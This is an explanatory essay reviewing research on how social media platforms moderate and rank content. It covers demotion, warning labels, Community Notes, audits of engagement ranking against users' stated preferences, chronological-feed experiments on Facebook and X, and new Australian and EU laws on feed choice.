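Recommending the videos less often could also have been pointless if people kept finding them elsewhere. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, tested this by tracking links on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of known conspiracy videos and of videos from a network of politically extreme channels trended downward on both sites. This suggests that YouTube's recommendations had helped these videos spread on other platforms.

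However, Reddit users began to share more videos from channels that specialize in conspiracy theories. Buntain and colleagues worry that the policy may have helped less blatant videos from the same producers. We would expect this if producers adapted by making videos just mild enough to avoid demotion, but fans might also have been looking for the channels themselves. YouTube has never published a list of the videos it demoted, so nobody outside the company can settle the question.

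### Warning labels

A warning label leaves the post up and is meant to change how readers judge it. There is strong experimental evidence that labels work. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in false posts and willingness to share them, though how much depends on the label and the post.

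One worry was that labels would fail with people who distrust fact-checkers, a distrust that is more common among Republicans in the United States. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that labels worked somewhat better on people who trusted fact-checkers, but also reduced belief in labeled content and sharing of it among the least trusting quarter, and showed no sign of backfiring.

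In these experiments, participants saw labels on most of the false headlines. On a real platform most false posts have no label, and readers may take the missing label as a sign that a post is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, show that this inference is reasonable. Their model allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, but a simpler version is enough to show the logic. Suppose a reader thinks half of all headlines are true, and believes that fact-checkers examine a share c of headlines, make no mistakes, and label only the false ones. Then

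chance that an unlabeled headline is true = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)) = 1 / (2 − c)

To a reader who believes that fact-checkers examine 20% of headlines, an unlabeled headline has a 56% chance of being true. If the reader believes they examine 60%, the chance is 71%. A platform that advertises its fact-checkers but labels few posts could therefore mislead people the most.

Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 people to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a "disputed" tag. The tags modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but the same participants rated the untagged headlines as somewhat more accurate than a control group did. In another experiment, with 1,568 people, the researchers also put "TRUE" tags on some true headlines. This eliminated the increase in belief in untagged headlines, because a missing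 tag now meant only that nobody had checked the headline.

Whether labels reduce belief in falsehoods overall depends on the share of false headlines they cover. Suppose a label lowers belief in a false headline by 10 percentage points, and seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabeled false headline by 1 point. Labels would then reduce belief in falsehoods overall only if they covered more than one false headline in eleven. These numbers are invented, but a platform that labels very few false headlines could plausibly increase belief in falsehoods overall. Labeling true stories as well would be a safeguard that takes little extra work for stories fact-checkers have already examined.

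### Community Notes

X has tried to increase coverage by handing the work to volunteers. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. A simple vote would let the larger side win, so X instead fits a model of roughly this form:

rating = rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

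The model learns raters' viewpoints from their ratings, by finding people who tend to like the same notes. It discounts approval that comes from sharing a note's slant, and X displays the note only if the remaining helpfulness is high enough.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right likes note A, while 80% of each side likes note B. Note A wins a simple vote by 90% to 80%. But if left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, the model's estimate for a rater in the middle is 50% for note A and 80% for note B, so note B scores higher. This is called a bridging rule, and some researchers have also applied the idea to ranking whole feeds.

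The rule makes it harder for one party to take over the program, but it also means that notes appear later and on fewer posts. A note must collect ratings from people who usually disagree, and an accurate note on a divisive subject may never get them. In October 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group and frequent critic of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X was not showing the note to all users on 209 of those posts (74%).

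Notes reduce the spread of a post once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed about 40,000 posts and compared those that received a visible note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, posts got 46% fewer reposts and 14% fewer views than they would have without it. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only about 12% for reposts and 5.5% for views, because so much of the spread happened before the note appeared.

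If notes appear on 26% of misleading posts, as in the election sample, and cut each of those posts' lifetime reposts by 12%, total reposts of misleading posts fall by about 3% across the platform. This estimate is rough because it assumes that posts with and without notes are equally popular. A 3% drop would be very hard to detect in noisy engagement data, which may explain why Chuai and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no significant fall in engagement with misleading tweets after the program's launch. They also thought that notes arrived too late.

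### Meta's retreat and the case for design

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and copy Community Notes. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) reported that the company would also loosen its hate-speech rules and review less serious violations only after a user complained, instead of scanning for them automatically. Ten current and former employees expected much more harmful speech as a result, and they were much more concerned about the looser speech rules than about the loss of the fact-checkers. Platformer wrote that the cut in automatic scanning might matter most, which fits the fact that software can scan far more posts than fact-checkers can read.

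Meta dropped its ranking penalty for misinformation at the same time. A "false" rating used to add a label and push the post down the feed, whereas a volunteer's note only adds a label. Platformer pointed out that notes on X often took longer to appear than professional fact-checks, and that many cited articles by the organizations Meta had stopped funding.

There are few measured results. Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 put bullying and harassment at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, up from 0.06–0.07% in the previous quarter, and violent and graphic content at about 0.09%, up from 0.06–0.07%. The company also said it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The changes in prevalence are small and cover only one quarter, and the report gives no such figure for misinformation. Reactions to low-quality news outlets rose after January 2025, but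 Meta also restored political content that month, so the rise can't be attributed to the end of fact-checking.

Moderation has also become harder for outsiders to check. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which supplied data for the studies of vaccine removals and repeat offenders. Platformer describes its replacement as much more limited.

Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook researcher, thinks critics of Meta's announcement should have focused on product design instead of moderation. In *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, he cites an estimate that fact-checkers completed only 302 checks in the United States in January 2020, for a platform with hundreds of millions of American users. Even those checks probably came too late, because false news spreads so fast. Iyer argues that moderation in general has the same problems, that it depends on hurried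 human judgment, and that its mistakes feed a belief in censorship that some influencers exploit. He considers it essential for a limited set of harms, but would otherwise rely on design changes such as adding friction or no longer rewarding comments and shares on sensitive topics. His main question about the announcement was whether Meta would undo the changes of this kind it had already made.

Defenders of fact-checking can reply that 302 counts verdicts, and one verdict can apply to a very large number of posts. In March 2020, according to Platformer, Meta displayed warnings on 40 million posts about COVID-19. That figure shows how software can apply the work of a few people to millions of posts, though it isn't directly comparable because it comes from the start of a pandemic and isn't limited to the United States. Meta also said that 95% of people who saw a warning chose not to view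 the post. Without a figure for posts that had no warning, this is weak evidence that the warnings worked, since people scroll past most posts anyway.

Alexios Mantzarlis, who helped Meta set up its fact-checking program, told Platformer that fact-checkers flagged the right more often because the right shared more misinformation. He also said that much of what they flagged was probably spam and clickbait rather than political content.

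Iyer's number is therefore a good argument against relying on fact-checkers alone, but a weak one against the whole system, in which classifiers found copies and ranking reduced their reach. Moderation and design also overlap more than he suggests. He presents "break the glass" measures as design changes that avoid judging what people say, but one of Facebook's measures in 2020 demoted posts according to the predicted chance that they broke a rule.

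The number of posts a remedy covers may matter less than who sees those posts. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election, and that less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-skeptical content between 2016 and 2019. A few well-chosen interventions could in principle reach most of that exposure. But Budak and colleagues also find that these heavy consumers tend to seek the material out, so they are the most likely to replace whatever a platform removes. If they go straight to the pages and channels they already follow, they are also the least likely to notice a change in ranking.

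## Audits of what engagement ranking shows compared with what users say they want

Platforms remove, demote or label posts that somebody has judged harmful, but most posts in a feed have not been judged. Audits are one of the few ways outsiders can learn how ranking treats those posts.

### Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both sets.

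Participants then rated every tweet, with the two feeds shuffled together. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said whether it attacked the other side and how it affected their feelings toward the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 usable surveys. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which guards against selectively reporting striking results.

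| Average rating | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
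| Reader's change in feeling toward the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wants tweets like this (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants tweets like this, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The standard deviation in the last column measures how much the ratings varied between participants' chronological feeds.

Twitter's ranking raised the share of hostile tweets by more than a third, which amounts to only one extra hostile tweet in every 32. Milli and colleagues cite an estimate that people see about 30 tweets in a session, so a typical user would see roughly one more hostile tweet per session. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, since Twitter tests its rankings for whether users come back. But readers reported more of all four emotions the study measured, including anger.

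Overall, participants liked the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's, and they liked its political tweets less. If engagement were only a noisy measure of value, ranking by it should still pick better posts than ordering by time. For political tweets it did worse, so whatever draws engagement probably also makes users like these tweets less, and anger is the obvious candidate. But the ranked feed also included tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, and people may value strangers' political opinions less.

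The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. This probably matters little for the main result, because hostility rose for both left-leaning and right-leaning participants. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, in case participants were too quick to see anger in their opponents. The results were broadly the same.

### The limits of a snapshot

The audit is good evidence of what Twitter selected because it used people's own accounts rather than invented ones. But it measured participants' feelings immediately after they read a tweet. They reported feeling a little worse about the other side, and that feeling may have faded by the evening. Testing for lasting effects requires experiments that assign feeds at random, such as the one by Gauthier and colleagues.

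A chronological feed also doesn't show what Twitter would be like without engagement ranking. People follow some accounts because they found them through the ranked feed, and users who have learned what spreads write tweets that appear in both feeds. If ranking has made everyone's tweets angrier over the years, both feeds contain the extra anger, so comparing them doesn't measure it.

The ranking system can also change from one week to the next. While the researchers were collecting data, Platformer reported that Twitter had created a special system to show users Elon Musk's tweets first.

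### Ranking the same tweets by users' answers

Milli and colleagues used the last survey question to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets from the two feeds made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

Tweets in the new feed were happier than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and less angry, partisan and hostile. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat is shown two tweets that insult Republicans and two that insult Democrats, and asks for more of the first kind and less of the second. A feed that follows those requests has half as much hostility, all of it aimed at Republicans.

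The simulated feed also contained fewer political tweets from the other side, and reading its tweets left participants feeling no better about their opponents than reading those in the ranked feed did. A study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues looked at race and religion instead of politics, and found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to the user's own group. The results may differ because people who would disown a preference for their own race are willing to defend one for their own party.

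The two feeds together gave the simulation only about 18 different tweets per participant to choose from, so it could leave out only about eight. Engagement ranking had already selected half of the pool. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets might find polite ones from the other side that users would be glad to see.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. An average score of about 0.5 means that participants wanted at least half of the tweets, so around nine or more of a typical participant's 18 tweets tied for first place. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show users more of their own side. This didn't lower the feed's score by the participants' own ratings, because it only chose between tweets that they had scored equally.

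### Personal values and replies on X

A person's answer about a single tweet may depend on their mood. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking with people's basic values, which are more stable. It used 19 values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and conformity to rules. Participants reported their own values, and a language model trained on human judgments labeled the values that each post expressed.

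In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that collected their ranked feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. The researchers estimated whether a followed account's post was more or less likely to be promoted into the ranked feed if it expressed each value. Because they compared only posts from followed accounts, strangers' posts couldn't distort the result as they might have in the Twitter audit.

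The researchers then compared the order in which a person ranked the values with the order in which X amplified them. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n values without ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose someone ranks five values in the order caring, independence, nature, tradition, conformity, and X amplifies them in the order conformity, independence, caring, tradition, nature. The differences in rank are 2, 0, 2, 0 and 4. Their squares add up to 24, so the rank correlation is 1 − 144/120 = −0.2.

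The posts available from accounts users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The correlation between users' values and what X amplified was −0.150. The table gives the amplification correlation by party, along with the correlations for the posts users engaged with over the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
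| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The Republican figure is close to what a ranking that ignored values would produce. In a replication it was slightly positive, at 0.037, while the Democratic figure was −0.199. The difference between the parties therefore seems reliable, but it isn't clear that X's ranking worked against Republicans' values. The negative correlations also describe how ranking changed the mix of posts, not the final feed. Since the available posts already matched users' values well, the final feed may still have reflected those values more than it contradicted them.

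Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply in order to argue, but the ranking system treats a reply as a sign of interest and shows them similar posts, which draw more replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published weights have counted a predicted reply as up to 27 times a predicted like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies would supply about 66% of the points at that ratio, and about 42% under the August 2026 weights, which count a reply as ten likes.

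There is little direct evidence for this loop. The engagement data covered 961 actions by 149 people, and a 6.8% reply rate would make about 65 of them replies. The researchers recorded the values of the posts that people replied to, not whether the replies were angry, and they write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the data when it reports that X's algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it".

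The gap between the parties could also have a simpler explanation. X amplified posts that expressed tradition, conformity and security, and held back posts about caring and protecting nature. If Republicans tend to value the first group more than Democrats do, X's ranking would suit them better even if nobody replied in anger.

### Whether to trust answers more than clicks

Economists generally trust revealed preferences, meaning what people's behavior suggests they want, more than survey answers. A survey answer has no consequences for the respondent, and people may give whichever one sounds respectable. That worry is reasonable for questions about gossip or celebrity photos. It is less convincing for the Twitter audit, because participants were willing to ask for tweets attacking their opponents, and people are unlikely to say that to look good.

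Clicks have the opposite weakness, because they don't show whether people regret what they clicked on. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal preferences. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But after recommendations based on ideal preferences, they were more likely to feel that their time had been well spent, and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This fits the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, and suggests that companies that rank by clicks could lose customers. However, people's willingness to return was only a stated preference.

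*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. Of the 38 people who passed the screening, 34 engaged with low-quality news in the first feed but then gave that category at most one coin. A single reaction was enough to count as engagement, so this result probably overstates how often people engage with news they would rather avoid.

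The researchers interviewed 21 of the 34 people and analyzed 20 of the interviews. Each participant arranged posts from a set of 15 for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants placed reliable sources near the top, and their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did.

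That last result differs from the Twitter simulation, in which stated preferences reduced exposure to the other side. The design of this study may explain the difference. Participants were choosing posts for an imaginary activist, and it is easier to prescribe opposing views for someone else than to ask for them yourself. The researchers had also deliberately balanced the set of posts.

Four participants ended up with rankings similar to the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable. Asking users what they want can't get them accurate news if they don't recognize it, so a platform that cares about accuracy also needs a measure that doesn't depend on their judgment, such as publisher ratings.

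Users' answers are probably better evidence than their clicks of whether a post was worth their time, but they aren't especially good evidence of whether the post was true or good for anyone else. A person can still want to see insults against their opponents after thinking it over. If showing those insults is harmful, the case for showing fewer of them has to rest on something other than the user's preferences.

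Some kinds of behavior reflect users' values better than others. In the X study, likes and reposts matched people's values about as well as their choice of accounts to follow did, and only replies matched less well. If the researchers are right about replies, a platform could move its feed closer to users' values by giving replies less weight, without surveying anyone.

In practice, platforms combine engagement with what users say they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Engagement still dominates, partly because users click far more often than they answer survey questions, which makes clicks easier to predict.

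### Less politics, including reliable news

Answers also depend on the question. People asked whether they want posts like a particular one can accept a calm political report and reject an insult, but they can't make that distinction when asked only whether they want less politics. In 2021, Facebook began a test in which it removed some political content for a small group of users in four countries and surveyed them about it, according to CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021). The company reported "positive results" and extended the test to four more countries.

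In the Twitter audit, participants wanted the political tweets in their chronological feeds just as much as tweets in general, and objected mainly to those that engagement ranking had picked. Such a survey could therefore mislead, because users of an engagement-ranked feed might say they want less politics when they would be happy with better political tweets.

Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78% in the years that followed. They also sorted the 40 outlets into three groups of similar size by reliability rating. Between the peak around the 2020 election and the low point in 2023–24, reactions per post fell by 86% for low-quality outlets, 65% for medium-quality ones and 79% for high-quality ones. The two clearest drops came in spring 2022 and mid-2023, close to the dates when Meta extended the policy.

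Showing less of the whole topic therefore hurt reliable outlets nearly as much as unreliable ones. The gap in reactions per post between low-quality outlets and high-quality ones, which favored the low-quality outlets, shrank by about a third, but the next estimates show that this didn't last.

| Estimated reactions per post | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
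| June 2023 to March 2024 | 677 | 524 | 395 |
| April to early December 2024 | 1,345 | 560 | 337 |
| Early December 2024 to mid-February 2025 | 2,163 | 1,487 | 528 |

During 2024, while Meta was still limiting political content, low-quality outlets went from getting 1.7 times as many reactions per post as high-quality outlets to getting four times as many. Around the time Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, reactions rose by about 60% for both groups, so the ratio hardly changed. The margins of error are wide, and the last period covers only about two months. But low-quality outlets had also pulled ahead around the 2016 and 2020 elections, and limiting political content as a whole didn't stop them from doing so again in 2024.

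## Experiments that replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones

To measure how a ranked feed affects its readers, researchers have to give different people different feeds and wait for any effects to appear. They usually compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which removes the ranking objective without replacing it.

Changes in use and satisfaction would help show whether engagement is just a noisy measure of value or favors posts that hook or harm people. However, researchers have measured use much better than satisfaction.

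### Facebook's unranked feed of 2018

In February 2018, a month after Facebook announced MSI, one of its researchers almost entirely switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of its about 2.1 billion monthly users, or roughly a million people. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz described the leaked results in his newsletter, *Big Technology*, in 2021.

People engaged much less and hid 50% more posts. They also saw more ads, so Facebook made more money. The researcher attributed this to people having to scroll further to find anything interesting. Posts from groups rose to the top of the feed. People also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. Facebook normally held these posts back because users complained about their quality.

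The rise in hidden posts is the best sign that people disliked the chronological feed, since engagement could also fall because a feed is less provocative. But people who scroll further see more posts, and will hide more of them even if the posts are no worse. If they saw 20% more posts, for example, the 50% rise in hidden posts would be only a 25% rise per post seen.

The result also depends on which posts the feed included, not only on their order. A feed limited to followed accounts would have avoided part of the problem by leaving out the pages that friends had commented on. The extra ad revenue counts against the view that Facebook kept ranking for quick profit, though the gain would have disappeared if people had later visited less often.

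### The 2020 election study

Two years later, outside academics ran a much more careful test with Meta. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned some of about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the US election.

The people who moved to a chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content, fewer slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

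Ordering posts by time probably made the feed both more civil and less trustworthy because it ended two effects of Facebook's ranking. The ranking had promoted posts that drew comments, which helped arguments spread, and had demoted publishers that fact-checkers had repeatedly faulted.

Despite these changes, issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge and the other main attitudes in the study did not differ detectably between the two groups after three months.

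Bagchi and colleagues challenged the comparison in a 2024 letter to *Science*, which had published the study. They pointed out that Facebook's emergency measures were in force during part of the experiment, so the "normal" ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual. They estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24% after the company changed its ranking in early November. Such changes don't affect a chronological feed, which doesn't rank posts by score. If the two feeds had normally contained equal shares of misinformation, a 24% cut in the ranked feed alone would have left the chronological feed with a share 32% higher than the ranked feed's.

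Guess and colleagues replied that their results describe the feeds as they were during the study, and accepted that a different ranking algorithm might have produced different results. This defense of the experiment is fair, but it limits what anyone can conclude about the feeds in ordinary times.

The criticism matters most for the finding on untrustworthy sources. Facebook gave reliable publishers extra weight for only about a month, so the distortion over the whole study was probably smaller than 32%, though other emergency measures ran for longer. The criticism matters less for the null result on attitudes. Having less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed would have made the two groups' feeds more alike and an effect harder to find, but the feeds still differed a good deal in how much political and uncivil content they showed.

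### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could run the third experiment without the platform's help because in 2023 X let users choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the tabs, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Among those who let a browser extension record their setting, 89% were using the assigned feed.

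Before the study, 24% of the participants had been using X's chronological feed and 76% the ranked one, which was the default. This allowed two experiments, one that turned ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed and one that turned it off for people who had been using the ranked feed. Meta's study only tested turning ranking off.

The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

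| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
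| Follows a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of turning ranking on are statistically significant except the last, but none of the effects of turning it off are significant. The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 1.8 to 13 for Zelensky. A study with this many questions will also find some changes by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Chance alone would rarely produce a shift that large (p = 0.004). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

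The researchers had 3,759 people for the test of turning ranking off and 1,206 for the test of turning it on, so a small sample doesn't explain the absence of a reversal. For policy priorities, judging by the published figures, the effect of turning ranking off was between about −1 and +3 points, which rules out a reversal of 4.7 points.

Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these measures rarely change within a few weeks. An opinion about this month's news is easier to shift than a feeling someone has held about a party for decades.

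### Accounts that people keep following

To see what the ranking did, the researchers used the browser extension to record the first 100 posts each participant would see under each setting.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
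| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

X's ranking made a mostly liberal feed slightly less liberal, though liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by roughly two to one. It also replaced many posts from journalists with posts from activists and entertainers.

The proposed reason for the lasting effect is that people follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed. Someone might see a conservative activist there, like what they read and follow the account. If that person later switches to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from accounts they follow.

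The chronological feeds provide the best evidence that ranking changes what people would see without it. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were following more conservative activists after seven weeks. If they had gone back, the share of their posts that came from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who started on the ranked feed and switched to the chronological one showed no comparable change in whom they followed.

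The claim that ranking's effects persist calls for caution, because Gauthier and colleagues compared two different groups and never turned ranking on and then off again for the same people. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and were more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match, but people who seek out the chronological tab may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as a wish for control.

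New follows also can't explain the whole change in opinion. Turning ranking on raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 points and the share without a positive view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. Unless the follow figures are too low, some people must have changed their minds without following anyone new, presumably because of posts they saw in the ranked feed. We don't know how long those changes last.

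Even so, the study changes how to interpret Meta's null result. Most of Meta's participants had probably used ranked feeds for years before the experiment. If ranking had influenced their politics by leading them to particular pages and groups, a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from the same sources. The null result is therefore good evidence that three months without ranking did little to change people's attitudes, but poor evidence that ranking never influenced them.

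Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In another they cite, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced net reported votes for Trump, though the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

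But the explanation may apply less well to Facebook, where many connections are friends and relatives whom people know from elsewhere, though it could still apply to pages and groups. X also attracts people who want to read about politics, and its ranking happened to favor one side. So the null result from Meta is less reassuring than it looked in 2023, but nobody has shown that Facebook's ranking changed users' opinions.

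### Laws on switching ranking off

Legislators have meanwhile decided that users should be able to choose their feed. Australia has gone furthest, with a draft plan that Albanese and Wells, the prime minister and the communications minister, presented in *My feed, My Way* in September 2026. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose as their default either a feed with personalized recommendations or one made up of the friends and creators they follow.

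Parliament passed the plan into law as the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The vote was 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, where the government needed the Greens' support. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador objected that its penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

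*Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) describes the switch for turning off algorithmic feeds as the most visible change for ordinary users. Platforms will have to keep the switch easy to find. A breach of the wider duty can cost a company A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Australia's new feed switch is not available yet. The duty to offer it takes effect after 12 months, and GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the government is still consulting on the rules for feeds. Those rules will determine which services must offer the choice and how the controls work.

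Much of the argument in September was about whether personalized ranking should be the default. Wells declined to make it opt-in, Rintoul reported in *Social media laws*. Most experts thought opt-in would have been better, according to Pearlman (2026) in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. A prompt that forces a real choice would make the default matter less, but many people dismiss prompts without reading them and would be left with the default.

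The X experiment suggests that the timing of the choice may matter too. An established user who opts out keeps every account the ranking system led them to follow. A new user who opts out on the first day avoids that influence but must find accounts worth following with little help. The law will probably affect new users more than existing ones, although existing users have had time to get tired of their feeds.

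The Australian plan also doesn't require a chronological feed. It specifies whose posts appear but, as GeekRadar points out, not their order. A platform could apparently comply by showing only posts from followed accounts, even if it still ranked them by predicted comments. In the notation used earlier, that would change the list of candidates but not the weights.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. A chronological feed of followed accounts meets that requirement, but so does a list of the most-liked posts in the country, which still ranks by engagement and would favor whatever provokes the most people.

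Neither law, then, guarantees the feed that the experiments tested.

### Mosseri's objection and what people prefer

Two days after Australia published its draft, Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, warned reporters there that with a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said that such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

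Ranking by time gives each account a share of the feed in proportion to how often it posts. Suppose someone follows 90 friends who each post once every ten days and 10 brands that each post five times a day. The friends supply 9 posts a day and the brands 50, so the brands are 10% of the accounts and 85% of the feed. The X data are consistent with Mosseri's point, since news outlets supplied more than twice as large a share of the chronological feed as of the ranked one. Frequent posting may also help explain why political content rose in the 2020 study, if political pages post more often than people's friends do.

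Constantin replies that professional accounts post so often because ranked feeds rewarded them for it. That may be true, but a chronological feed rewards frequent posting even more directly, so these accounts would be unlikely to post less.

Constantin's other reply is better. The law's supporters want less engagement and less time on the platform, so Mosseri's 50% is not by itself an argument against the law. The figure is also a maximum, though it is at least plausible, because Guess and colleagues found substantial declines in both time and activity on Instagram.

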